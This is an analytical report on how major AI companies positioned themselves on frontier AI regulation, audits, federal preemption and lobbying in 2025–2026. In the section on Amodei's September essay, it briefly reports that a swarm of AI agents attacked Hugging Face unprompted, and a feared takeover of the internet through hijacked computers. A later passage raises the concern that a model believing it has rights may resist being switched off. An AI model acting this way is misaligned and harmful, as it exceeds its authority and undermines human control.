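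This worry is greater for Microsoft than for a company that sells only models. Suppose a German hospital builds a records tool on an American model bought through Azure, and the model suddenly becomes unavailable. Anthropic or OpenAI would lose a customer for one model. But the hospital might also decide not to depend on an American company for its email, files and servers, and Microsoft would then lose business that had little to do with AI. European governments were already discussing "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control, and each new order from Washington would strengthen the argument for buying local.

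Google, which also sells cloud services abroad, had partly addressed this problem in its white paper by suggesting reciprocity agreements, under which a model that passed FARO's checks would automatically count as verified in other countries. These agreements would resemble the mutual recognition that Smith had asked for in 2023, and they would save Google from repeating tests in several countries. But the Council on Foreign Relations expected Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body, and Gondwe warned that countries relying on FARO's approvals would import its priorities and blind spots.

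Reciprocity would help with only one of the two assurances Smith wanted, which he called access to markets and access to supply. A FARO certificate might persuade Germany to admit an American model, but it would not stop the American government from switching the model off. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the use of export controls on models already in service, or at least require notice and a reason. Smith didn't ask for either in the interview, and neither did Google in its paper.

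Nadella joined others in praising Hassabis's plan the following week, according to Axios. This was the closest Microsoft came in those two months to backing a particular regulator. The plan would place duties on organisations with their own frontier models, so OpenAI would do most of the compliance work as long as it trained most of the models Microsoft sold.

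## August to December 2026: audits, federal bills and the White House accord

By the summer of 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accepted that outsiders should check frontier models in some way, but they disagreed about how often, how thoroughly, and who should see the results. State legislators voted on audits before Congress had settled on an approach. Google opposed the strictest of these audits. Microsoft isn't known to have taken a side, and its AI chief called for regulation throughout the autumn without naming a bill.

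### Yearly audits in Illinois

In late May, a month before Google published its FARO paper, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and annual reports that summarise independent outside testing, according to a press article that SoylentNews reposted. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent. Violators may face civil penalties, but private citizens can't sue under the law. Governor J.B. Pritzker had promised to sign the bill, and by August it was law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

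Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures that the law requires. This is mainly a procedural audit, like the one that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. It is narrower than the word "testing" suggests, because that word implies that outsiders will examine the models themselves.

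OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company was pushing for similar laws in other states. If Congress wouldn't pass one national rule, OpenAI could get close to one by persuading each state to copy the same text. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, said the leading developers already did this kind of testing voluntarily and the law would make it a baseline for everyone.

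Chamber of Progress, an industry group that includes Google and had also fought SB 1047, opposed the bill. The group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told Wired that Illinois "would force companies to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors" under a regime with plenty of liability and no standards. The complaint about standards is weak if the audit is procedural, because the company's own safety plan is the standard. The complaint about auditors is fairer, because few firms had ever audited a frontier developer. A California committee had wanted to delay audits until 2030 for that reason.

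Google can't have objected to yearly audits as such, because it proposed them itself a month later. Under its proposal, the reports would go confidentially to a federally supervised body, whereas the Illinois bill would require a public summary. That difference might explain why Google would let an association fight the bill, but the association may also have acted without Google's encouragement. Neither Google nor Microsoft is known to have commented on SB 315 in its own name.

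Neither Google nor Microsoft is known to have taken a public side on two California bills from 2025 that dealt with the shortage of trusted auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that certification help a developer defend itself in court. SB 813 resembles FARO in that a private body would do the checking under public supervision, but the supervisor would have been a state.

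### The Massachusetts proposal

In July the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with much stricter audits. It would require independent reviews of the catastrophic risks of leading developers' frontier models at least every 120 days, which no state had required before, according to Ryan. The evaluators would assess whether a model could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. They would reach their own conclusions, regardless of what the developer's guidelines allowed. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to stop a company from developing AI.

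| | Illinois law | Massachusetts Senate proposal | Google's June paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every 120 days, plus a yearly compliance review | Every year |
| What outsiders check | Whether the developer follows its own guidelines and makes the required disclosures | How dangerous the models are | Whether the developer follows its own framework; the models themselves at some later date |
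| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The public | FARO, in confidence |

Suppose a developer's guidelines call for extra safeguards only when a model can attack a power grid without human help. Its newest model can't do that, but can guide a moderately skilled hacker through the whole attack. An auditor in Illinois would find that the company had followed its guidelines, while an evaluator in Massachusetts could publish a finding that the model was dangerous.

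Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It has urged states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. Public reviews would also suit Anthropic because it markets itself on its reputation for safety.

OpenAI preferred that every state follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison is fair on cost, but a car changes very little between inspections, while a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in a year. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's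 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan site hostile to Anthropic. A yearly audit could miss all four for months, and so could a review every 120 days if the last one was in early October.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared. The state could not block a release, and the reviews would run on a calendar schedule regardless of when models launched. Any delay would therefore have to come from the work of helping evaluators, or from a company's reluctance to launch a model shortly before a critical public report. Supporters of the bill would probably welcome the second kind of delay.

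Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Google's reasons are less well known than OpenAI's, but the proposal differs from Google's June paper in every row of the table above. It would also put a state in charge of risks on which Google wanted Washington to lead. This was the second time Google had opposed a state bill Anthropic was willing to accept.

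The proposal was not yet law when Ryan reported on it on 20 August, because the House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to it. Healey, who was running for re-election and trying to attract AI companies to the state, had left the audits out of her own version of the economic development bill. The end of July used to be the deadline for such decisions, but new rules let legislators hold formal sessions later to vote on bills that the two chambers are still negotiating, according to *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026). The proposal could therefore still pass after July.

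### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came closer than any other House bill to giving the industry a single national standard. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models above the 10^26 threshold. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers would presumably have federal duties in the same areas.

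The July wording would have ended the Massachusetts proposal, because its reviews every 120 days would be a new obligation to undergo outside audits. It might not have affected SB 53, because California had been enforcing that law since January. The effect on Illinois's SB 315 is less clear, because the legislature had already passed it but no company had to obey it until 2027. A court might have had to decide whether its audits counted as new.

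On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes the clause to floor preemption, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Under floor preemption, Massachusetts could still adopt its reviews, and a developer would have to meet the federal duties plus whatever the strictest state added.

Companies have much less reason to support the bill because it would set only a federal minimum, which is much less than the override of state laws that Google requested in 2025. The one advantage for companies is that they would no longer have to consider states with weaker laws or none, but those were not the states they had complained about.

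Neither Google nor Microsoft is known to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, when the bill still contained its stronger preemption clause, Trahan's office quoted praise from nine organisations. CCIA, the trade association to which Google belongs, was not among them. CCIA may have disliked the duties that came with the clause, or Trahan's office may not have asked it.

CCIA does want federal preemption. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws discourage AI use. Broadband Breakfast points out that the assumptions are CCIA's own. The assumptions also have little to do with the FRONTIER Act, which deals with the safety duties of a handful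 of developers. The state laws that might deter a hospital or an employer from adopting AI mostly concern how organisations use it.

The same analysis counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. That is still a lot of new laws for a company to track in one year, and CCIA has had little success in stopping them one by one. It opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

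Other supporters of preemption have argued that a partial version defeats the purpose. Londono (2026) wrote *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, about a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. He thought a federal law would help consumers and companies only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

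Anthropic took a different view, but its own proposal also drew criticism. In September a draft federal bill leaked after Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. The draft left states in charge of areas such as child protection, whistleblowers and liability. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and then narrowly. Mowshowitz reproduced Cimino's response in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answered that the draft was nowhere near that standard.

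Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members are seated in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Companies that were waiting for a federal law that overrides state laws may have missed their best chance to get one.

### Answers to Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm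 could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

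*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. The four biggest AI developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

This was a small step for Hassabis, whose July essay had already allowed for a coordinated slowdown. It would be a bigger step for Google, because an evaluator working alongside its engineers would see far more than an auditor given the predefined documents Google had suggested in June. Supporting the direction of Amodei's essay didn't commit Google to letting such evaluators in.

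Google also had a particular reason to be careful about Amodei's second step. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. This mattered most to Google, which was already under court supervision for its search monopoly. Hassabis's plan avoided much of this problem by assigning coordination to a standards body under government oversight.

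Microsoft wasn't one of the four. Its answer came from Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010. Patel interviewed him in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, a podcast episode of 17 September whose full title adds that Anthropic "is making it worse".

Suleyman's quarrel with Anthropic seems to have been about how developers train their models to see themselves. The episode's notes link to his essay warning against "model welfare", the idea that AI models may have interests that people should respect. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously. Suleyman has long argued that companies should not build AI that seems to be a person, and a model that believes it has rights might be harder to switch off. The notes also link to Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct, in which the company sets rules for itself.

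A few days later, Suleyman said that companies should not create things they can't control and that regulation isn't automatically bad (Gao, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*). *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) included Microsoft, with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies raising alarms about safety. But Suleyman's remarks are much vaguer than Smith's 2023 plan, because they give a reason to want rules without saying what the rules should be.

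### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, but Trump described it as "morally binding".

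Microsoft was not among the six, although it had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Its reasons are not public, and it may not have been asked to sign. The White House may have wanted only companies that train leading models, and Microsoft relied mostly on OpenAI's. Amazon, another large cloud provider, did not sign either, but Nvidia did, even though it earns nearly all its money from chips. Microsoft's absence may therefore mean little, and it avoided no legal duty by staying out, since the accord has no legal force.

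How much Google promised depends on what an "external auditor" does. Amodei later wrote that the accord had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. If so, Google accepted more than it had offered in its June paper. If an auditor only has to read documents once a year, Google promised roughly what it had already proposed. The accord is weak in the same way as the 2023 promises because no official has to check whether the companies comply. VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and "no real enforcement".

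The public campaign also annoyed some of the people it was meant to persuade. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October Washington was losing patience with AI executives, whom lawmakers had come to see as a political liability. That month Smith called for tighter regulation of AI, according to a Russian news report, *Директор Microsoft Сулейман призвал остановить разработку неуправляемого ИИ* (72news.ru, 2026), which mentions the call in a single sentence and doesn't specify what rules he wanted.

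### The statements of 30 November

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke about limits on AI within hours of one another. Suleyman did so in an Axios interview the same week. VandeHei and Allen described the companies as begging for someone to slow them down or stop them. That description fits Anthropic and OpenAI, but it overstates what the Google and Microsoft executives asked for.

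| Who | What should limit AI | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and a wait before a new model can help build the next | Congress, which would let the government block training or releases |
| Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold |
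| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Human control, with safety standards that change as AI advances | Governments, through an international agreement |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Regulation, and an end to work on anything a company can't control | Not specified |

Only Amodei's statement reads like the outline of a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles, including the waiting period, which would last 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety research, and had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) noted that Amodei presented his principles as a minimum and opposed broad preemption of state laws.

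Amodei also supported three bills to tighten export controls, including one requiring closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Google and Microsoft both run data centres overseas, and Smith had objected in 2025 to limits on how many chips customers in friendly countries could receive. Even companies that shared Amodei's safety concerns therefore had commercial reasons to scrutinise the measures he backed.

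That day Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted an international agreement on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis didn't put forward a plan of his own. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), he wrote that human oversight and evolving safety standards were essential as development sped up. He added that he looked "forward to working with governments to get this balance right".

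The text he endorsed is a little more specific. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and dangerous tools to be kept from bad actors. Burnham had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier. Britain hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

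Burnham's principles would not bind Google for at least a year, and might never do so. They were also less demanding than Hassabis's July plan. But Hassabis had not withdrawn his plan, and Britain was a sensible place to seek support for it. Trump had written in September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and the British government's AI Security Institute had about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

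Suleyman told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". According to 72news.ru, he thought any model able to act freely could harm people, development should slow down, and companies should give up products whose risks were too great. If they couldn't keep a system under control, they should stop building it. His statement of principle is stronger than Hassabis's, but it includes no institution, threshold or penalty, and each company would apparently judge for itself whether it was in control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) observed that Amodei's proposal was more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

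None of them went as far as Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejected a halt because he thought authoritarian states would build such systems first.

While Anthropic held back new frontier models and delayed training the next one, Google released its four Gemini 4 models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Critics of Amodei cited this as proof that one company's restraint simply helps its competitors. Google could answer, as Anthropic had before its own delay, that a slowdown has to bind everyone. But unlike Anthropic, Google had not visibly given anything up for its position.

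### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, had attacked these proposals since the summer. In August he named Amodei and Hassabis as the people behind the idea of a FINRA for AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China pulled ahead. He said the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

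Sacks's description fits Hassabis's plan, which would eventually make tests compulsory, better than Google's own paper, which asked developers only for an attestation before release. Sacks also argued that the body wouldn't really regulate itself, because it would report to the government. That weakens his charge a little, since companies find it harder to control a regulator that answers to someone else. However, industries have captured government agencies too.

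After Amodei's November essay, he repeated the charge in more detail, writing that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs whose only product is a single family of models, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep out later competitors.

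Sacks's argument about custom models bears on Google and Microsoft. Suppose a safety assessment costs $2 million per model, a made-up figure. Anthropic could spread the cost of one assessment over all its sales of that model. A bank that had adapted ten models for its own use would owe $20 million and would probably stop adapting them. The bank does much of this work on Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so both companies would lose business. Anthropic has far fewer customers of that kind and would lose little.

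The bank's obligations, if any, would depend on where legislators set the threshold. Anthropic's June framework exempted companies without large AI revenue or research spending, which would include nearly all such customers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also exempt them, because hardly any bank trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. But as VandeHei and Allen noted in reply to Sacks, safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. If legislators covered small models for that reason, they would create the problem Sacks described, and Google's and Microsoft's customers would be among the first to complain.

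## Does being diversified explain the positions?

Sacks's objection assumes that a company's revenue sources largely determine which rules it wants. If that were true, Google and Microsoft would usually have been on one side of these disputes, and OpenAI and Anthropic on the other. The table shows where each company stood and includes Amazon as a third diversified company. A dash means the company took no known public position.

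| Rule | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models, 2023 | Against | For | – | For | Wanted registration and testing |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed unless amended | – | – | Against | Accepted it after amendments |
| Blocking state AI laws, 2025 | For | For, by press report | For, by press report | For | Against |
| SB 53, 2025 | – | – | – | Wanted other ways to comply | For |
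| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Illinois's yearly audits, 2026 | – | – | – | For | For |
| Massachusetts Senate's reviews, 2026 | Against | – | – | Against | For |
| White House accord, 2026 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

Only the Illinois law comes close to the expected split, since both model-only developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported it and a trade association that includes Google opposed it. Google and OpenAI agreed in five of the six cases where both took a side. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in three of six, not counting two cases where one of them asked for something in between. All three companies signed the EU code and the White House accord, so those cases don't distinguish them. Excluding those two cases, OpenAI agreed with Google in three of four cases and with Anthropic in one of four.

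The one clear difference between the groups is in the number of dashes, which fill 11 of the three diversified companies' 24 cells and none of the model-only developers' 16. Being diversified seems to affect whether a company speaks up more than which side it takes. OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly avoid a question about the only thing they sell, whereas Microsoft can stay silent on a frontier model bill and still have plenty to discuss with legislators.

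### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, office software and search, and both are far larger than their AI businesses. Diversification can't explain why they took opposite positions on licences in 2023, because both companies are diversified.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI may have influenced its position. Smith asked for licences nine days after Altman did, and both men rejected prior approval at the same Senate hearing in 2025. Microsoft's business customers, whose lawyers prefer clear rules, may also have influenced it. But Microsoft had the same customers in 2025 as in 2023, so they can't explain why Smith first wanted approval before release and then warned against it. OpenAI's position, or the change of government, explains that reversal better.

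Microsoft's customers may explain the parts of its position that didn't change. Smith asked for some national rules in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and in the first two of those years he also wanted countries to recognise one another's rules. In 2026 he worried about foreign customers losing access to American models. Google has consistently said that existing regulators should deal with the uses of AI, which would keep a new AI agency away from search and advertising.

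The evidence mostly contradicts the prediction that cloud companies would fight duties on cloud hosts. Microsoft proposed such duties in 2023. Google is not on record as objecting to those in SB 1047, although its trade associations objected loudly. Google's 2026 paper left hosts out, which fits the prediction, but the plans from OpenAI and Hassabis also focused on developers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

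OpenAI and Anthropic both sell only models, yet they took opposite sides on SB 1047, the fight over state laws and the Massachusetts reviews. This suggests that selling only models doesn't produce a particular attitude to rules. Anthropic was the exception in all three cases, more often than either Google or Microsoft was.

Anthropic differs from OpenAI in several ways that could affect its positions. It sells mostly to businesses, it advertises its caution to customers and investors, and an independent trust elects most of its board. Its founders also left OpenAI to set up a company with more emphasis on safety. It is impossible to tell from a single company which of these differences causes its positions, or whether its leaders just believe the dangers are greater than other executives do.

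Anthropic also did not always favor the stricter rule. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to remove enforcement before harm from SB 1047, and in June 2025 Clark thought New York's RAISE Act was too broad. By June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to block a release. Anthropic came to favor rules more strongly as it grew, which fits the fixed-cost argument, but OpenAI also grew and went from asking for licences to a plan under which no official could stop a launch.

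### Amazon

Amazon earns most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing. It also develops its own models, called Nova, and holds a stake in Anthropic about as large as Google's. It signed the White House promises in 2023 and the EU code in 2025. According to the Financial Times, its lobbyists joined the 2025 push to block state AI laws. Amazon isn't known to have published a plan for a frontier regulator.

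If Amazon's behaviour is normal for a diversified company, Microsoft's 2023 paper and Google's 2026 paper need explaining. Each company published its plan while it had a strong interest in a leading model, Microsoft through OpenAI and Google through Gemini. Amazon's own models have never been among the leaders.

Amazon's case also suggests that investors do not always follow the policy positions of the developers they fund. Microsoft's position on licences moved with OpenAI's. Amazon and Google have similar ties to Anthropic, but neither joined it in backing SB 1047 or the Massachusetts reviews. Microsoft may have been supporting a supplier more than protecting an investment, because its own products depended on OpenAI's models in 2023.

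### Disagreement inside the companies

Google's June 2026 paper and Hassabis's July essay came from people whose salaries depend on the same revenue. Google's paper proposed only an attestation before release, while Hassabis wanted compulsory tests. That gap is wider than the one between Google's paper and OpenAI's plan, neither of which gave anyone clear power to stop a release.

A person's job may matter here as much as the company's business. Hassabis runs a laboratory and has worried publicly about AI for years. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) notes that he, Altman and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Google's policy office, by contrast, answers for search, advertising, YouTube and the cloud as well as Gemini. Microsoft's executives differ in a similar way. Suleyman says companies should stop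 building what they can't control, while Smith, a lawyer, talks about transparent rules and reliable supply.

A company's response to a real bill is a better guide to which group prevails. That summer, despite Hassabis's essay, Google opposed the reviews in the Massachusetts bill, the only bill that year that would have required outsiders to reach their own conclusions about its models. Like Hassabis's standards body, the Massachusetts evaluators would have judged how dangerous the models were. But they would have worked for a state and published their findings, and Google may have objected to those features.

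### Changes from year to year

Advertising supplied about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue throughout this period. Over the same years Google opposed a central AI body, asked Washington to override state laws, and then proposed a central AI body. Alphabet's business model hardly changed, so it can't be the main cause of such large changes in Google's positions.

Political conditions changed at about the same times as the companies' positions. In 2023 senators of both parties were drafting licensing plans, and OpenAI and Microsoft supported the idea. In 2025 witnesses denounced prior approval at a Republican chairman's invitation. After the government withdrew Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, executives at all these companies spoke in favor of federal rules or outside checks. Microsoft is diversified and OpenAI is not, but they moved together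 in 2023 and again in 2025.

Diversification could still influence how far a company moves. Microsoft's 2026 statements were vaguer than its 2023 ones, and Google's plan included neither fines nor the power to block a release, while Anthropic's included both. But OpenAI's plan didn't include the power to block either, so this comparison can't establish that diversification was the cause.

### A comparison of five companies' proposals

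*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, Tech Policy Press, 2 November 2026) is the most systematic comparison of company proposals. It covers the five "most vocal" major developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon. It sorts each company's main policy statements into three areas: whether to slow or stop development, how to govern the development and disclosure of models, and how governments and companies should act together. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues describe it as an initial compilation and plan to update it.

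They considered the disagreement over slowing or stopping frontier development the most consequential one. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a release. Microsoft, in its 2023 paper, wanted licences. Google would have developers certify their own models. OpenAI's documents didn't address whether the government's testing body should be able to halt a release. Meta rejected any review before release and offered instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead. So the three diversified companies differed from one another, as did the two model-only developers.

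Both model-only developers wanted compulsory whistleblower protection across the industry, which the researchers' summary doesn't list as a position of Google, Microsoft or Meta. The Markup reported that Google and Microsoft had also said little about whistleblowers in their letters on SB 1047. A diversified company might be warier of such a law because it has many more employees who could use it. But OpenAI also had its own reason to support protection, because in 2024 it had been heavily criticized for agreements that discouraged departing employees from speaking against it.

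Google joined a July 2026 statement in favor of open models. It releases some open models, called Gemma, and sells computing power that customers use to run other developers' open models. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain less from customers switching to models that anyone can download.

The choice of documents strongly affects the comparison. The researchers judged Microsoft mainly on the 2023 paper, although Smith warned senators against approval requirements in 2025, so Microsoft appears to favor stricter rules than it probably did by November 2026. For OpenAI, they used its public policy agenda and an essay by Lehane. OpenAI's June blueprint was clearer because it ruled out letting the testing body approve or block a model.

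Pielemeier and colleagues also treated executives' personal essays differently by company. They counted Amodei's as a source for Anthropic and relied entirely on Zuckerberg's for Meta, but used only the corporate paper for Google. If they had included Hassabis's essay, Google's entry would have contained a proposal for a body that could eventually keep an unsafe model off the American market, and Google would have looked much closer to Anthropic.

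### Lobbying disclosures

Federal lobbying reports offer some evidence of what companies do beyond their public statements. Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter how much they spent and on which subjects. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) give totals for two quarters two and a half years apart. Microsoft's figure for 2026 is a minimum from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which relays The Verge's finding that Microsoft had spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021. The counts of lobbyists are from Tanglis and O'Grady, who work for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

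| Company | July to September 2023 | January to March 2026 | Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $4.3 million | $4.4 million | 48 |
| Google | $3.0 million | $2.9 million | 45 |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | at least $2 million | 63 |
| Anthropic | at least $50,000 | $1.6 million | 28 or fewer |
| OpenAI | not listed | $1.0 million | 28 or fewer |

Google's and Amazon's lobbying spending was almost the same in both quarters, although in between, AI rules had gone from an idea at Senate hearings to law in California and Europe. Anthropic's grew from almost nothing to $2.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's reached $1.5 million, both company records. The diversified companies already had large Washington offices that could take on AI policy, while the model-only developers had to build theirs.

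Anthropic spends a much larger share of its revenue on lobbying than Google does. Alphabet spent $13.1 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), or about 0.003% of its revenue. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, according to Quartz (2026), or about 0.07% of its revenue, a share twenty times as large. The gap fits the idea that a company with one business cares more about rules on that business, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a Washington office has a minimum cost whatever the company earns. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's share had fallen to about 0.01% because its revenue had grown so quickly.

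None of these totals covers AI alone, because each lobbying report gives a single total for all subjects. In 2023 Axios listed privacy, content moderation, children's safety, tax, competition and trade among the subjects on which the technology companies lobbied. Some subjects also overlap with AI. Export controls on chips are both a trade issue and a frontier model issue, and a lobbyist asking for faster data centre permits is working for both Azure and Copilot. A meeting about competition may deal with Google's search monopoly, its stake in Anthropic, or both.

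To measure AI lobbying more closely, Tanglis and O'Grady searched the reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, self-driving vehicles or data centres, and counted every lobbyist who reported one of these subjects at least once in the year. Google's 45 include any who worked for Waymo, its sister company that runs self-driving taxis, so some may never have discussed Gemini. They also warn that the method misses lobbying under vaguer labels, such as "energy infrastructure", and that the people they counted work on many other issues. By comparison, Alphabet had 88 lobbyists on all subjects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

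Microsoft had more AI lobbyists in 2025 than any organisation except the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, and put Microsoft among the three biggest spenders, with Meta and Google. Yet 2025 was also the year Microsoft said least in public about frontier rules. Its lobbyists may have spent the time on data centres and government contracts, but a lack of public letters doesn't mean that a company was inactive.

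Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that even a well-labelled lobbying report doesn't record which side a company took. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic wants them tighter, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has long argued against them.

The totals are also only roughly comparable, because companies can use different definitions of lobbying. Nvidia reported under a tax code definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Spending below the reporting thresholds doesn't appear at all, which could leave out a start-up's lobbying but not Google's. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) gives the current thresholds as $16,000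 a quarter for a company's own lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm.

California's reports have the same limits. Companies that employ lobbyists there must report what they spent each quarter and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill or whether they supported it. In the summer of 2024 Google opposed SB 1047 and a bill that would have made it pay news publishers, so any total it reported for those months covers both.

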